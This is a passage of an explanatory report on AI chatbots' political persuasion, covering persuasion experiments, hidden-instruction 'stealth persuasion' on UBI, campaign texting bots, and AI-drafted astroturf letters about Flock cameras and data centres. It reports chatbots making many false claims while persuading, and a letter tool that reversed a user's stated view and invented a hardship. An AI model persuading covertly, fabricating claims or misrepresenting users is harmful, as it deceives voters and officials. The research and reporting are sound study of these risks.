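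Conversations persuaded people much more than written messages did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, a message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from interaction, but their study was much smaller. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

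Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training raised its effect by about 1.6 points. The pattern was clear among open models that the researchers had prepared in the same way. It disappeared among commercial models, because companies give their models different further training, known as post-training, and this seems to matter more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than they estimate would come from a hundredfold increase in computation.

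OpenAI did not publish what it had changed, so the researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. Having a model imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had almost no effect. In a more effective method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and another model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose the most promising one. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models that had started at 7.3, but only about 0.6 to that of commercial models.

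It also raised a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop. A company that refuses to let its chatbot campaign for a data centre therefore cannot prevent somebody else from building a chatbot that is nearly as persuasive.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others were instructions to use personal stories, appeals to the listener's own moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner draws out a person's views at length before arguing. The most effective prompt was an instruction to use facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals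 and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the conversations, and confirmed a sample of the counts with professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions.

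This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the claims themselves persuade people. The researchers assigned the prompts at random but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or better organised. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, with a plausible range from 0.05, which is almost no relationship, to 0.99.

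### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the claims were true. They had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate all 466,769 of them on a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

The most persuasive combinations were less accurate. Prompts that asked for high-quality facts and evidence led to more factual claims, but a larger share of them were wrong. With these prompts, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.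 Choosing the most promising of several drafts lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made about 22 checkable claims in each conversation. Six or seven of these (nearly 30%) were false or misleading, compared with about one in the average conversation.

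The experiments suggest that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers explicitly told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than it did under the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt and was slightly less persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance. Across all the conditions, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation for the link between inaccuracy and persuasion is that a model prompted to produce many facts quickly runs out of accurate ones. Listeners apparently respond to how much evidence they hear and cannot tell which parts of it are wrong.

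An honest sponsor could mislead people in this way without meaning to. A press officer who invents a figure about a data centre's water use knows it is false, but a developer who asks a chatbot to argue from evidence may never learn which of its figures were wrong, because the chatbot makes different claims to each resident and nobody reads all the conversations.

### Candidates, ballot measures and campaign advertisements

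People often hold opinions on policy loosely, and they may be more stubborn about candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. The study covered the United States, Canada and Poland, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that brief chats with AI chatbots moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they had liked less.

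Facts and evidence about policy again persuaded better than talk about a candidate's character, according to a Japanese-language press release from Nature Asia (2025). The models again made inaccurate claims, and in every country those that supported the right-wing candidate made more of them. This happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", according to a commentary quoted in the English release from Nature Asia (2025). Telling a chatbot to be honest is therefore a weak safeguard, and voters on one side of a contest may hear more false claims than voters on the other.

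Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure, the closest any of these experiments comes to a referendum like Janesville's. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and no opposing campaign answered the chatbot's arguments.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people and seven recent models. In the first experiment, some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that argued the same side. Relative to a group that saw an unrelated video, the campaign video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised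 it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points. A technical fault prevented participants from seeing the video on that issue, so the researchers adapted an estimate of its effect, 5.9 points, from an earlier study.

These numbers look larger than the effects in the British experiments partly because Chen and colleagues counted supporters. Somebody who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counts as a new supporter, even though the change of opinion may be slight. Some of the chatbot's advantage over the video may come from people spending more time with it, since a typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot.

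In the second experiment, every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8, although the margins of error overlap. All the models were more effective when arguing for the position Democrats favour. Chen and colleagues cannot say whether this is because of the models, the two issues or the people who initially held each view. The companies' safeguards rarely stopped the models from arguing for a side. No model refused in the first experiment, and in the second Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead.

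Chen and colleagues also reused the facts-and-evidence prompt from the British experiments, but this time it did not help overall. The table gives the prompt's results in the second experiment, in percentage points of added support.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
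| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of these gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is large, and its predecessor GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7. When Chen and colleagues had another model rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations, heavy use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's views changed. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to ring a state representative, had the strongest relationship with change, while confronting the person was associated with less change. The ratings can't show that these strategies caused the differences, since a chatbot may suggest ringing a representative only after the person has started to agree.

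This is the most serious challenge to the idea that models persuade by piling up facts, though it probably narrows the idea rather than refuting it. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims of every kind, while Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the sources and figures were. A conversation can be full of checkable claims without citing a source. A capable model told only to persuade already argues from facts, so asking it for more may make it lecture. The ideal number of facts seems to depend on the model, so a campaign would have to test each new model.

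Neither result supports the theory that persuasion depends mainly on a private profile of the listener. A sponsor with no data on the residents of Janesville could probably still shift the views of many who agreed to talk, by giving them relevant arguments and answering their objections. This is in one way more respectful than Bernays's plan to sell pianos by making music rooms fashionable, because residents hear reasons and can dispute them. But nobody can check 22 claims in the middle of a conversation, and all of them support the side the sponsor chose.

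The false claims look avoidable. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by nearly 5 percentage points and left them about as persuasive as before. If false claims can invalidate consent, a sponsor has good reason to check what its chatbot tells people, and this evidence suggests it would lose little influence by removing the errors.

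## How much AI persuasion reaches voters in ordinary life

Nearly all the experiments described so far paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but a real campaign has to find people who will do it unpaid. Its influence on a vote therefore depends on both how far a conversation moves the people who have it and what share of voters have it. If a conversation raises support by 20 points among the people who have it, but only one voter in 20 has it, support in the whole electorate rises by 1 point. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach, using the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it.

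### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The best evidence on both quantities comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice conversations, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Before any persuasion began, the 4,423 people who enrolled spent about four weeks using the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would know and trust it.

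In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot could bring up UBI only when a conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, and then only once, in a sentence or two. This is stealth persuasion, meaning persuasion within an exchange that the recipient believes has another purpose. A control group of 1,106 used the chatbot without the instruction. The other 632 did too, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of UBI throughout. Most earlier experiments measured overt persuasion like this, in which the attempt to persuade is not hidden.

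The researchers chose UBI to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have backed similar ideas, and it comes up naturally in everyday questions about money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it. A nonprofit chaired by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has studied UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

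Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one overt conversation. To express this in votes, Velez and colleagues treated a survey question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal, and counted anyone neutral or opposed as a no. Stealth persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. The uncertainty range for stealth persuasion runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so its true effect could be zero.

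One reason for the small effect is that many people never received the message. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see UBI mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news page and suggested economic topics on its home screen. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention in the eight weeks. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and a company with a narrower subject would have even fewer chances to bring it up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

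Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the message also had little effect on the people who received it. Velez and colleagues estimate that, among people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side, stealth persuasion shifted views by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The third of users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that mentioned UBI totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

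An earlier test on the same service supports this explanation. In July the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, a hidden instruction made the chatbot argue that social media is good for mental health, while the others got a balanced account. The hidden advocacy moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, and by the end of September the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, but it suggests that a chatbot with a hidden aim can still persuade people when the conversation is already about the relevant subject. This is closer to the situation of a voter who asks about a data centre referendum if the company running the chatbot wants a particular result.

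### What users noticed

People in the stealth group felt slightly more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers, and that arguing more forcefully would make it easier to detect. They add that outside auditors could catch it by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

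The commercial risk may be smaller than this suggests. Ratings of bias and persuasion moved by only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so most users may have noticed nothing. The stealth group also used the chatbot about as much as everyone else during the eight weeks, although the researchers paid all participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

Those payments are one reason to expect less persuasion in ordinary life than in the experiment. The choice of subject is another, since people hold firmer views on most contested issues than they do on UBI. Other features of the design suggest that persuasion could be stronger in ordinary life. The hidden instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade, although the British experiments found that such training could make models more effective. Participants had used the service for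 only about four weeks beforehand, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasive information. A company with a popular chatbot would have users who had trusted it for years and had no such warning. It is unknown how long the effects on views of UBI lasted, because the researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later when the first effect proved so small.

### Campaigns that text voters

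Stealth persuasion is mainly an option for a company that runs a popular chatbot. A campaign without one has to start the conversation itself, and in 2026 many American campaigns did so by text message. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). He had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lacked constituents' buy-in, but his campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters, which he justified as another way to make people feel heard.

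*A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* (Campaigns & Elections) describes one such service, Convos, which prepares a chatbot using a candidate's biography, policies and events supplied by the campaign. Voters then receive a short opening text that invites a reply. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person usually writes and sends this first message, and the AI takes over when somebody answers (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). CBS News reports that the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds.

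Most voters ignore campaign chatbots. In a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a Democratic-aligned group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to promote the candidate Chris Taylor to voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, which is about 1%. In the opening message that the station quoted, the sender called itself a "virtual assistant", so those who replied had some notice that they were talking to a machine. Even if all 10,000 had shifted as much as the participants in the overt UBI conversation, Taylor would have gained about 2,100 votes, or 0.2% of the people texted. Some replies may have been a single hostile word, so the real gain was probably smaller.

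Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about 1%. One of its partners, Marty Santalucia, said that 5 to 10% of people respond, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures are consistent if the company counts only the longer exchanges as conversations, because 10 to 20% of 5 to 10% is 0.5 to 2%. The company reported these numbers itself and has an interest in making them look good.

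The number of such campaigns is growing quickly. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, and its chief executive told NPR that the company hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. But more texts may not lead to proportionally more conversations. A woman in Cleveland who got up to five political texts a day said they made her "super, super annoyed" and that she couldn't tell who had sent them.

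### Voters who ask a chatbot

Some voters seek out a chatbot's advice themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spends hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He tells it that he usually votes Republican but not for followers of Donald Trump's political movement, and it compares the candidates by his criteria. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

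A chatbot that helps people pursue goals they already have is not engineering consent, because no sponsor chose the outcome. But a sponsor that controlled the chatbot would have its best opportunity to persuade in these conversations, because they last longer than a passing remark about UBI and the voter has asked for help.

People rarely ask chatbots for voting advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, used a narrower definition of politics and found that about half a percent of conversations in April and May were political. Only 3% of those political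 conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May, compared with states that voted later.

Use rose much further as the general election approached. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). In the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, election-related activity made up just over 1% of use, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure covers several weeks and all of the company's products.

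Velez and colleagues cite the September figures as evidence that political conversations are rare. Those figures measure the share of conversations, but a campaign needs to know the share of voters who have them. If each user had 50 conversations a month, and each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about the election, about 23% of users would have at least one such conversation that month. The true share is probably lower, because some people ask many election questions and most ask none. According to a review of polls in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), between 8% and 40% of American adults report having used AI for election information, depending on the survey question.

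Ballot measures may be an exception to people's general reluctance to ask chatbots for voting advice. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. A local vote on a data centre has no party labels beside the choices and often gets little news coverage, so it is the kind of vote people seem most willing to ask a chatbot about.

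### How memory changes the answer

Two voters who ask ChatGPT the same question may get different answers, because it can draw on a memory of each user's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton University, measured this difference in the last four days before the midterms, using 160 ChatGPT users recruited in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions from each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two AI models from different companies then rated how far each answer favoured either party, with no indication of which answers had used memory.

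With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. It recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One of the larger changes involved a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. The raters scored the answer without memory as neutral, and the answer with memory as favouring the Democratic side as strongly as their scale allowed.

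These results are preliminary, and they measure the answers, not whether anyone changed their mind. The average tilt is very small, and because it pulls Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, it would tend to cancel out in an evenly divided electorate. A sponsor needs all the answers to lean the same way. The tilt may still make people surer of what they already think. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users may leave such a conversation "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

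### From conversations to votes

Suppose that 48% of voters support a data centre shortly before a referendum, that talking to the developer's chatbot raises support by 21 points among the voters it reaches, and that nobody else changes their mind. Overall support then rises by 21 points multiplied by the share of voters reached. If the chatbot reaches 5% of voters, support rises by 1.05 points to about 49%, and the project loses. If it reaches 10%, support rises by 2.1 points to about 50.1%, and the project wins. At the 1% response rate from Wisconsin, support would reach 48.2%.

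The developer therefore needs to reach about 9.5% of voters to draw level, if the conversation really raises support by 21 points. That figure, from the UBI experiment, is better read as an upper limit because the participants were taking a paid survey, whereas a voter can ignore a text or stop replying. Participants also gave their opinions immediately after the conversation. If the effect faded to about two-fifths within a month, as in the British experiments, it would fall to about 8 points, and the developer would have to reach roughly a quarter of the electorate.

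The 21 points also combine movement in two directions, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. About 60% of the participants started out in favour of UBI, so most heard arguments against it, and a supporter who became neutral counted as a changed vote. Supporters moved by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. A developer wants only to increase support. If 48 of every 100 people it reaches already support its project, a 21-point increase means winning over 21 of the other 52, or about 40%. A campaign could improve its chances by contacting only undecided voters, as Defend Our Courts tried to do, but that would leave fewer people to contact.

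Participants also did not hear from an opposing campaign. In a real referendum, opponents of the data centre could warn voters about the developer's chatbot, answer its claims or deploy their own chatbot.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need voters to answer a text message. The 1-point effect of stealth persuasion is an average across the whole group, including people who never heard the argument, so it only needs to be multiplied by the share of voters who use the chatbot. If a third of voters used it as heavily as the paid participants did, the result would shift by about 0.3 points. That would change the outcome only if support already stood at about 49.7%, and it's a separate question whether such an outcome would have any authority.

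## Campaigns to win public approval for AI in 2026

Few of the sponsors who sought public approval for AI in 2026 came within a percentage point of winning. Flock Safety, which makes surveillance cameras, lost an 11-0 vote in Tennessee, and voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In the congressional elections, groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate often advertised on other issues instead of AI.

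### Licence-plate cameras in Knox County

Flock's cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and its software reads the licence plates and stores the images in a database for the police. The sheriff's office in Knox County, Tennessee, had about 143 cameras and planned to install 270 more with state grant money, according to Farragut Press' *ALPR cameras being taken down after unanimous vote* (2026).

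In July 2026 Ashley Smith, a stay-at-home mother of four in the county, got a text message from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a nonprofit she had never heard of. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the group asked her to speak up for the cameras and offered to have AI draft an email to public officials. Smith noticed that she would get a draft only if she said she supported the cameras. She wrote her own email instead and warned her elected officials and a local blog about the campaign.

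Smith could learn little from the text about who was behind it. On its website, the group said Flock "brought experience with public safety technology" while Neighbors "independently designed and managed" the appeal to residents. Neither organisation answered Sledge's questions, and it is unclear who paid. In August the group texted Californians in support of a merger between the film companies Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery. Its spokesman, Tanner Kelly, said of that campaign, "We don't disclose funders", according to The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026).

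The group's directors had incorporated it only in June, and several had worked as political consultants. The Contrarian, an online opinion publication, recounts that the group called itself "Knox County Neighbors for Strong Communities" in Knox County. Residents traced it to an address in Washington, D.C., and a California phone number. The name hid the campaign's origins, much as the names of Bernays's front groups had hidden theirs.

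Critics called the campaign astroturfing, which means presenting a sponsor's campaign as spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. "There are no neighbors and there are no communities," said Craig Aaron of Free Press, an advocacy group critical of both Flock and the merger. When Kelly faced the same charge over the merger, he replied that hundreds of real people with real concerns were taking part. Both could be right, because a resident who wants the cameras can send a sincere letter through a campaign that somebody else started and paid for.

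The filter Smith described is harder to defend. Suppose 100 residents answer the text, and 30 support the cameras while 70 oppose them. If only supporters get a draft, the commissioners may receive 30 letters in favour and none against. Even if every letter were honest, the commissioners would get a false picture of opinion in the county.

### What the AI wrote

The drafts may also be unreliable. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026), a documentary producer who opposes the merger, describes trying the group's letter-writing tool during the merger campaign. She typed 14 words thanking California's attorney general for trying to block the merger. The tool produced a letter in her name urging him to drop his opposition. The letter also included a memory of when finding steady work "felt impossible", which she had never mentioned.

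Kelly later told her she had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards against invented personal details. People could read the letter before sending it, so most opponents would presumably have noticed that it argued for a position they opposed. A supporter might be less careful about an invented hardship in a letter they agreed with.

The merger letter campaign used software from Influent, which Kelly co-founded. MBEP's biography of his co-founder, *Nate Saletan, Co-Founder, Influent AI* (2026), says the company helps organisations "scale authentic participation". It is not clear whether the same software wrote the Knox County emails.

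Signal Cleveland, a local news site, uncovered a very similar campaign in Cleveland, Ohio, while the city was considering whether to renew its own contract for 100 Flock cameras. Residents got texts from "Sam with NDC", and one text linked to a poll with the logo of the National Diversity Coalition, a nonprofit in Los Angeles. The coalition's staff said that no Sam worked there and that they would take legal action against whoever was using its identity. One text gave a date for a council vote on the cameras, although nobody had introduced the legislation yet.

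People who clicked "support" had to say how crime had affected them or someone they knew, and AI turned the answer into an email to their council member. Council member Kris Harsh tried it with the comment "Crime hurts us all". The AI added that cameras could help find the people responsible and perhaps recover stolen goods. It also wrote, "This isn't about some big debate". Harsh said that he and each of his colleagues had received about 20 such emails, and he warned them about astroturfing.

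Clues in the web pages and emails seemed to point to a Californian lobbyist, who did not respond to Signal Cleveland. The city said it had known nothing about the texts. Asked whether Flock was involved, a company spokesperson said only that Flock was "supportive of Cleveland residents sharing their opinions". The council had not yet decided whether to renew the contract when Signal Cleveland published its report.

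In both cities, the campaigns used AI to try to influence officials, unlike the persuasion experiments, where chatbots tried to persuade the people they talked to. The campaigns made no argument to residents who disliked the cameras, and the rest did not need persuading. A council member can easily discount 20 identical form letters, because one organiser obviously wrote them all. When AI builds each letter around a different resident's experience, 20 people seem to have written their own. The AI is still tailoring each message, but to its supposed author instead of its reader.

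### The commission's vote

On 31 August the Knox County Commission voted 11-0 to remove the cameras within 30 days. Its ordinance also required their data to be destroyed, except for material in active investigations, and banned agreements with companies that supply the equipment, according to WPLN, a Tennessee public radio station. About 100 people packed the meeting room, many with signs against the cameras.

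Although Sledge describes this as a vote to cancel the Flock contract, the ordinance did not itself void one. The commissioners could not confirm that the sheriff's office had an active agreement with Flock, and several warned that a law that interfered with a contract might be unconstitutional. The county may still owe Flock money, and its new sheriff and mayor could start the process again.

The commissioners objected largely to how the sheriff's office had acquired the cameras. Its payments to Flock totaled $274,720, above the threshold for county approval, and the previous mayor had written to the company questioning whether the agreement was valid. One commissioner, Angela Russell, said members of the sheriff's office had not been "fully transparent". A campaign for public support in July could hardly repair a decision that had apparently bypassed the residents' elected representatives.

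The secrecy of the texts may have made things worse for Flock. Smith asked what a company that would "work this hard to deceive you to win a vote" would do with a database of everybody's movements. The question is fair, since residents have to trust whoever holds the data, but Neighbors says that it, not Flock, designed the campaign. Nobody has reported how many AI-drafted emails the commissioners received or whether the emails affected any of them.

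Opponents of the cameras also organised. *Tell Knox County Commissioners*, a web page from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, let residents send a ready-made letter against Flock. Such letters are an old and open form of lobbying. The commissioners could not treat either side's letters as a poll of the county, but anyone who used that page knew which organisation had asked them to write.

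### Advertising for data centres

The data centre campaigns had more money and relied mostly on ordinary advertising. On 31 August 2026, the day of the Knox County vote, the nonprofit Build American AI announced a campaign in favour of data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It told Axios that it had about $50 million available. In *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, Moore (2026) calls it a "dark money" group, meaning one that can spend on politics without disclosing its donors. Moore links it to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

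Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reports that the money was for paid advertisements, research, press coverage and "grassroots engagement". The group said the United States should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. It praised the governor of Texas for making companies pay for the infrastructure they use, and said new data centres "must benefit communities first".

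The Data Center Coalition, an industry body, had been advertising for longer. Since 2024 it has set up advocacy groups in eight states under names such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. Moore found that their advertisements in five states had nearly 54 million views on YouTube. One person may account for many of those views, but the audience is still far larger than any campaign chatbot has had.

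The coalition claimed in its advertisements that "across the nation, data centers are paying their own energy costs". Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputes this. He says that in most cases before regulators the companies are not covering the cost of building new power plants, and that agreements over transmission lines pass costs on to all customers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs among voters' main concerns, along with local control and the speed of AI's expansion. If Jacobs is right, the coalition was misleading people, without using AI, about one of their main concerns.

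Build American AI also appears in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which identified more than 80 influencers on X whom a marketing company, Urban Legend, had probably paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Their links went through a tracking address containing codes for the influencer and the campaign. Under terms Urban Legend once published, influencers earned a fee when a follower took a measurable action, such as clicking or signing up.

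Most of the posts did not mention any payment, so a follower would have taken them for the influencer's own opinion, just as a patient whose doctor recommends bacon would not know that a meat packer had suggested it. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. This is good evidence that the group used this method, but it does not show that the group paid for the other posts, whose sponsors are mostly unknown. The posts were more about selling chips to China and attacking AI companies as "woke" than about local data centres. AI may have written some of the material, since Model Republic describes editorials on one website the influencers promoted as largely AI-generated.

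Moore reports that Build American AI spent more than half a million dollars earlier in the year on a ready-made list of followers. Bernays also preferred to reach people through someone they already followed, and neither approach required a machine that could hold a conversation.

### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Ohio held 21 of the measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). They ranged from an advisory vote in Joliet to a ban written into the city charter of Edgewater, Florida. Janesville's measure gave residents a vote on future projects. In Piqua, Ohio, residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data centre for Meta.

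The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review of large industrial projects, including data centres. The vote kept the town's existing approval process but did not approve a data centre.

Opponents are more likely to force a vote where they expect to win, so 40 defeats out of 41 probably overstates how unpopular data centres are across the country. Still, in an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

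These results do not show that Build American AI wasted its $50 million. That figure is what the group had in the bank, not what it spent before the election. It announced its campaign nine weeks before the vote, said it would focus on issues rather than particular races, and planned to expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. Ohio and Wisconsin were among its first states, but it may not have campaigned on any of the local measures there.

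The group had held up Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states, but in November Democrats who had campaigned against the data centre build-out won the governorships of Georgia and Texas.

### Congressional races fought on other issues

Build American AI is allied with Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future gets its money from the AI industry, and by early September it had spent more than $28 million through its affiliates on House and Senate races, Moore reports. It supported candidates who shared its views on AI regulation. Its main rival, Public First Action, wants stronger regulation and gets part of its funding from Anthropic, which announced a $20 million donation in February 2026.

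Both networks backed candidates from both parties and made opposite partisan appeals to different voters. Praise for President Trump's policies, for example, helps a Republican in one district but would hurt a Democrat in another. Each network therefore chose messages that suited the local electorate, and these were often not about AI. The advertisements could be accurate and still leave viewers unaware of why the sponsor cared who won.

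This barely counts as engineering consent to AI, because nobody's opinion of AI has to change. Suppose a network helps elect ten Democrats who promised to oppose the president and ten Republicans who promised to support him, and all twenty then vote for the AI bill it wants. The network has gained twenty votes for the bill, though the electorates behind them may not have agreed on anything, including AI. Bernays's argument from competition doesn't help here either, because a rival can't answer an argument about AI that the network never makes.

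A candidate who wins this way has the authority of the office, including the power to vote on AI bills, but not necessarily a mandate on AI. A mandate is the claim that by electing someone, voters told them to carry out a particular policy. For that to be true, voters must at least have known roughly where the candidate stood on the issue, and it must have mattered to a good number of them. An advertisement about immigration doesn't tell voters where the candidate stands on AI or give them a reason to care about it.

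The candidate might reply that voters had other ways to find out. In the NBC exit poll, 56% said the issue had weighed heavily in their vote for Congress, a high share for an issue that many campaigns avoided. But a particular winner cannot tell from that figure which policy those voters wanted. Three-quarters of voters would oppose a data centre near them, so a candidate who favours light regulation would be rash to claim their support. A candidate who favours strict regulation has a somewhat better case, though voters can oppose a nearby data centre without wanting new rules for AI models.

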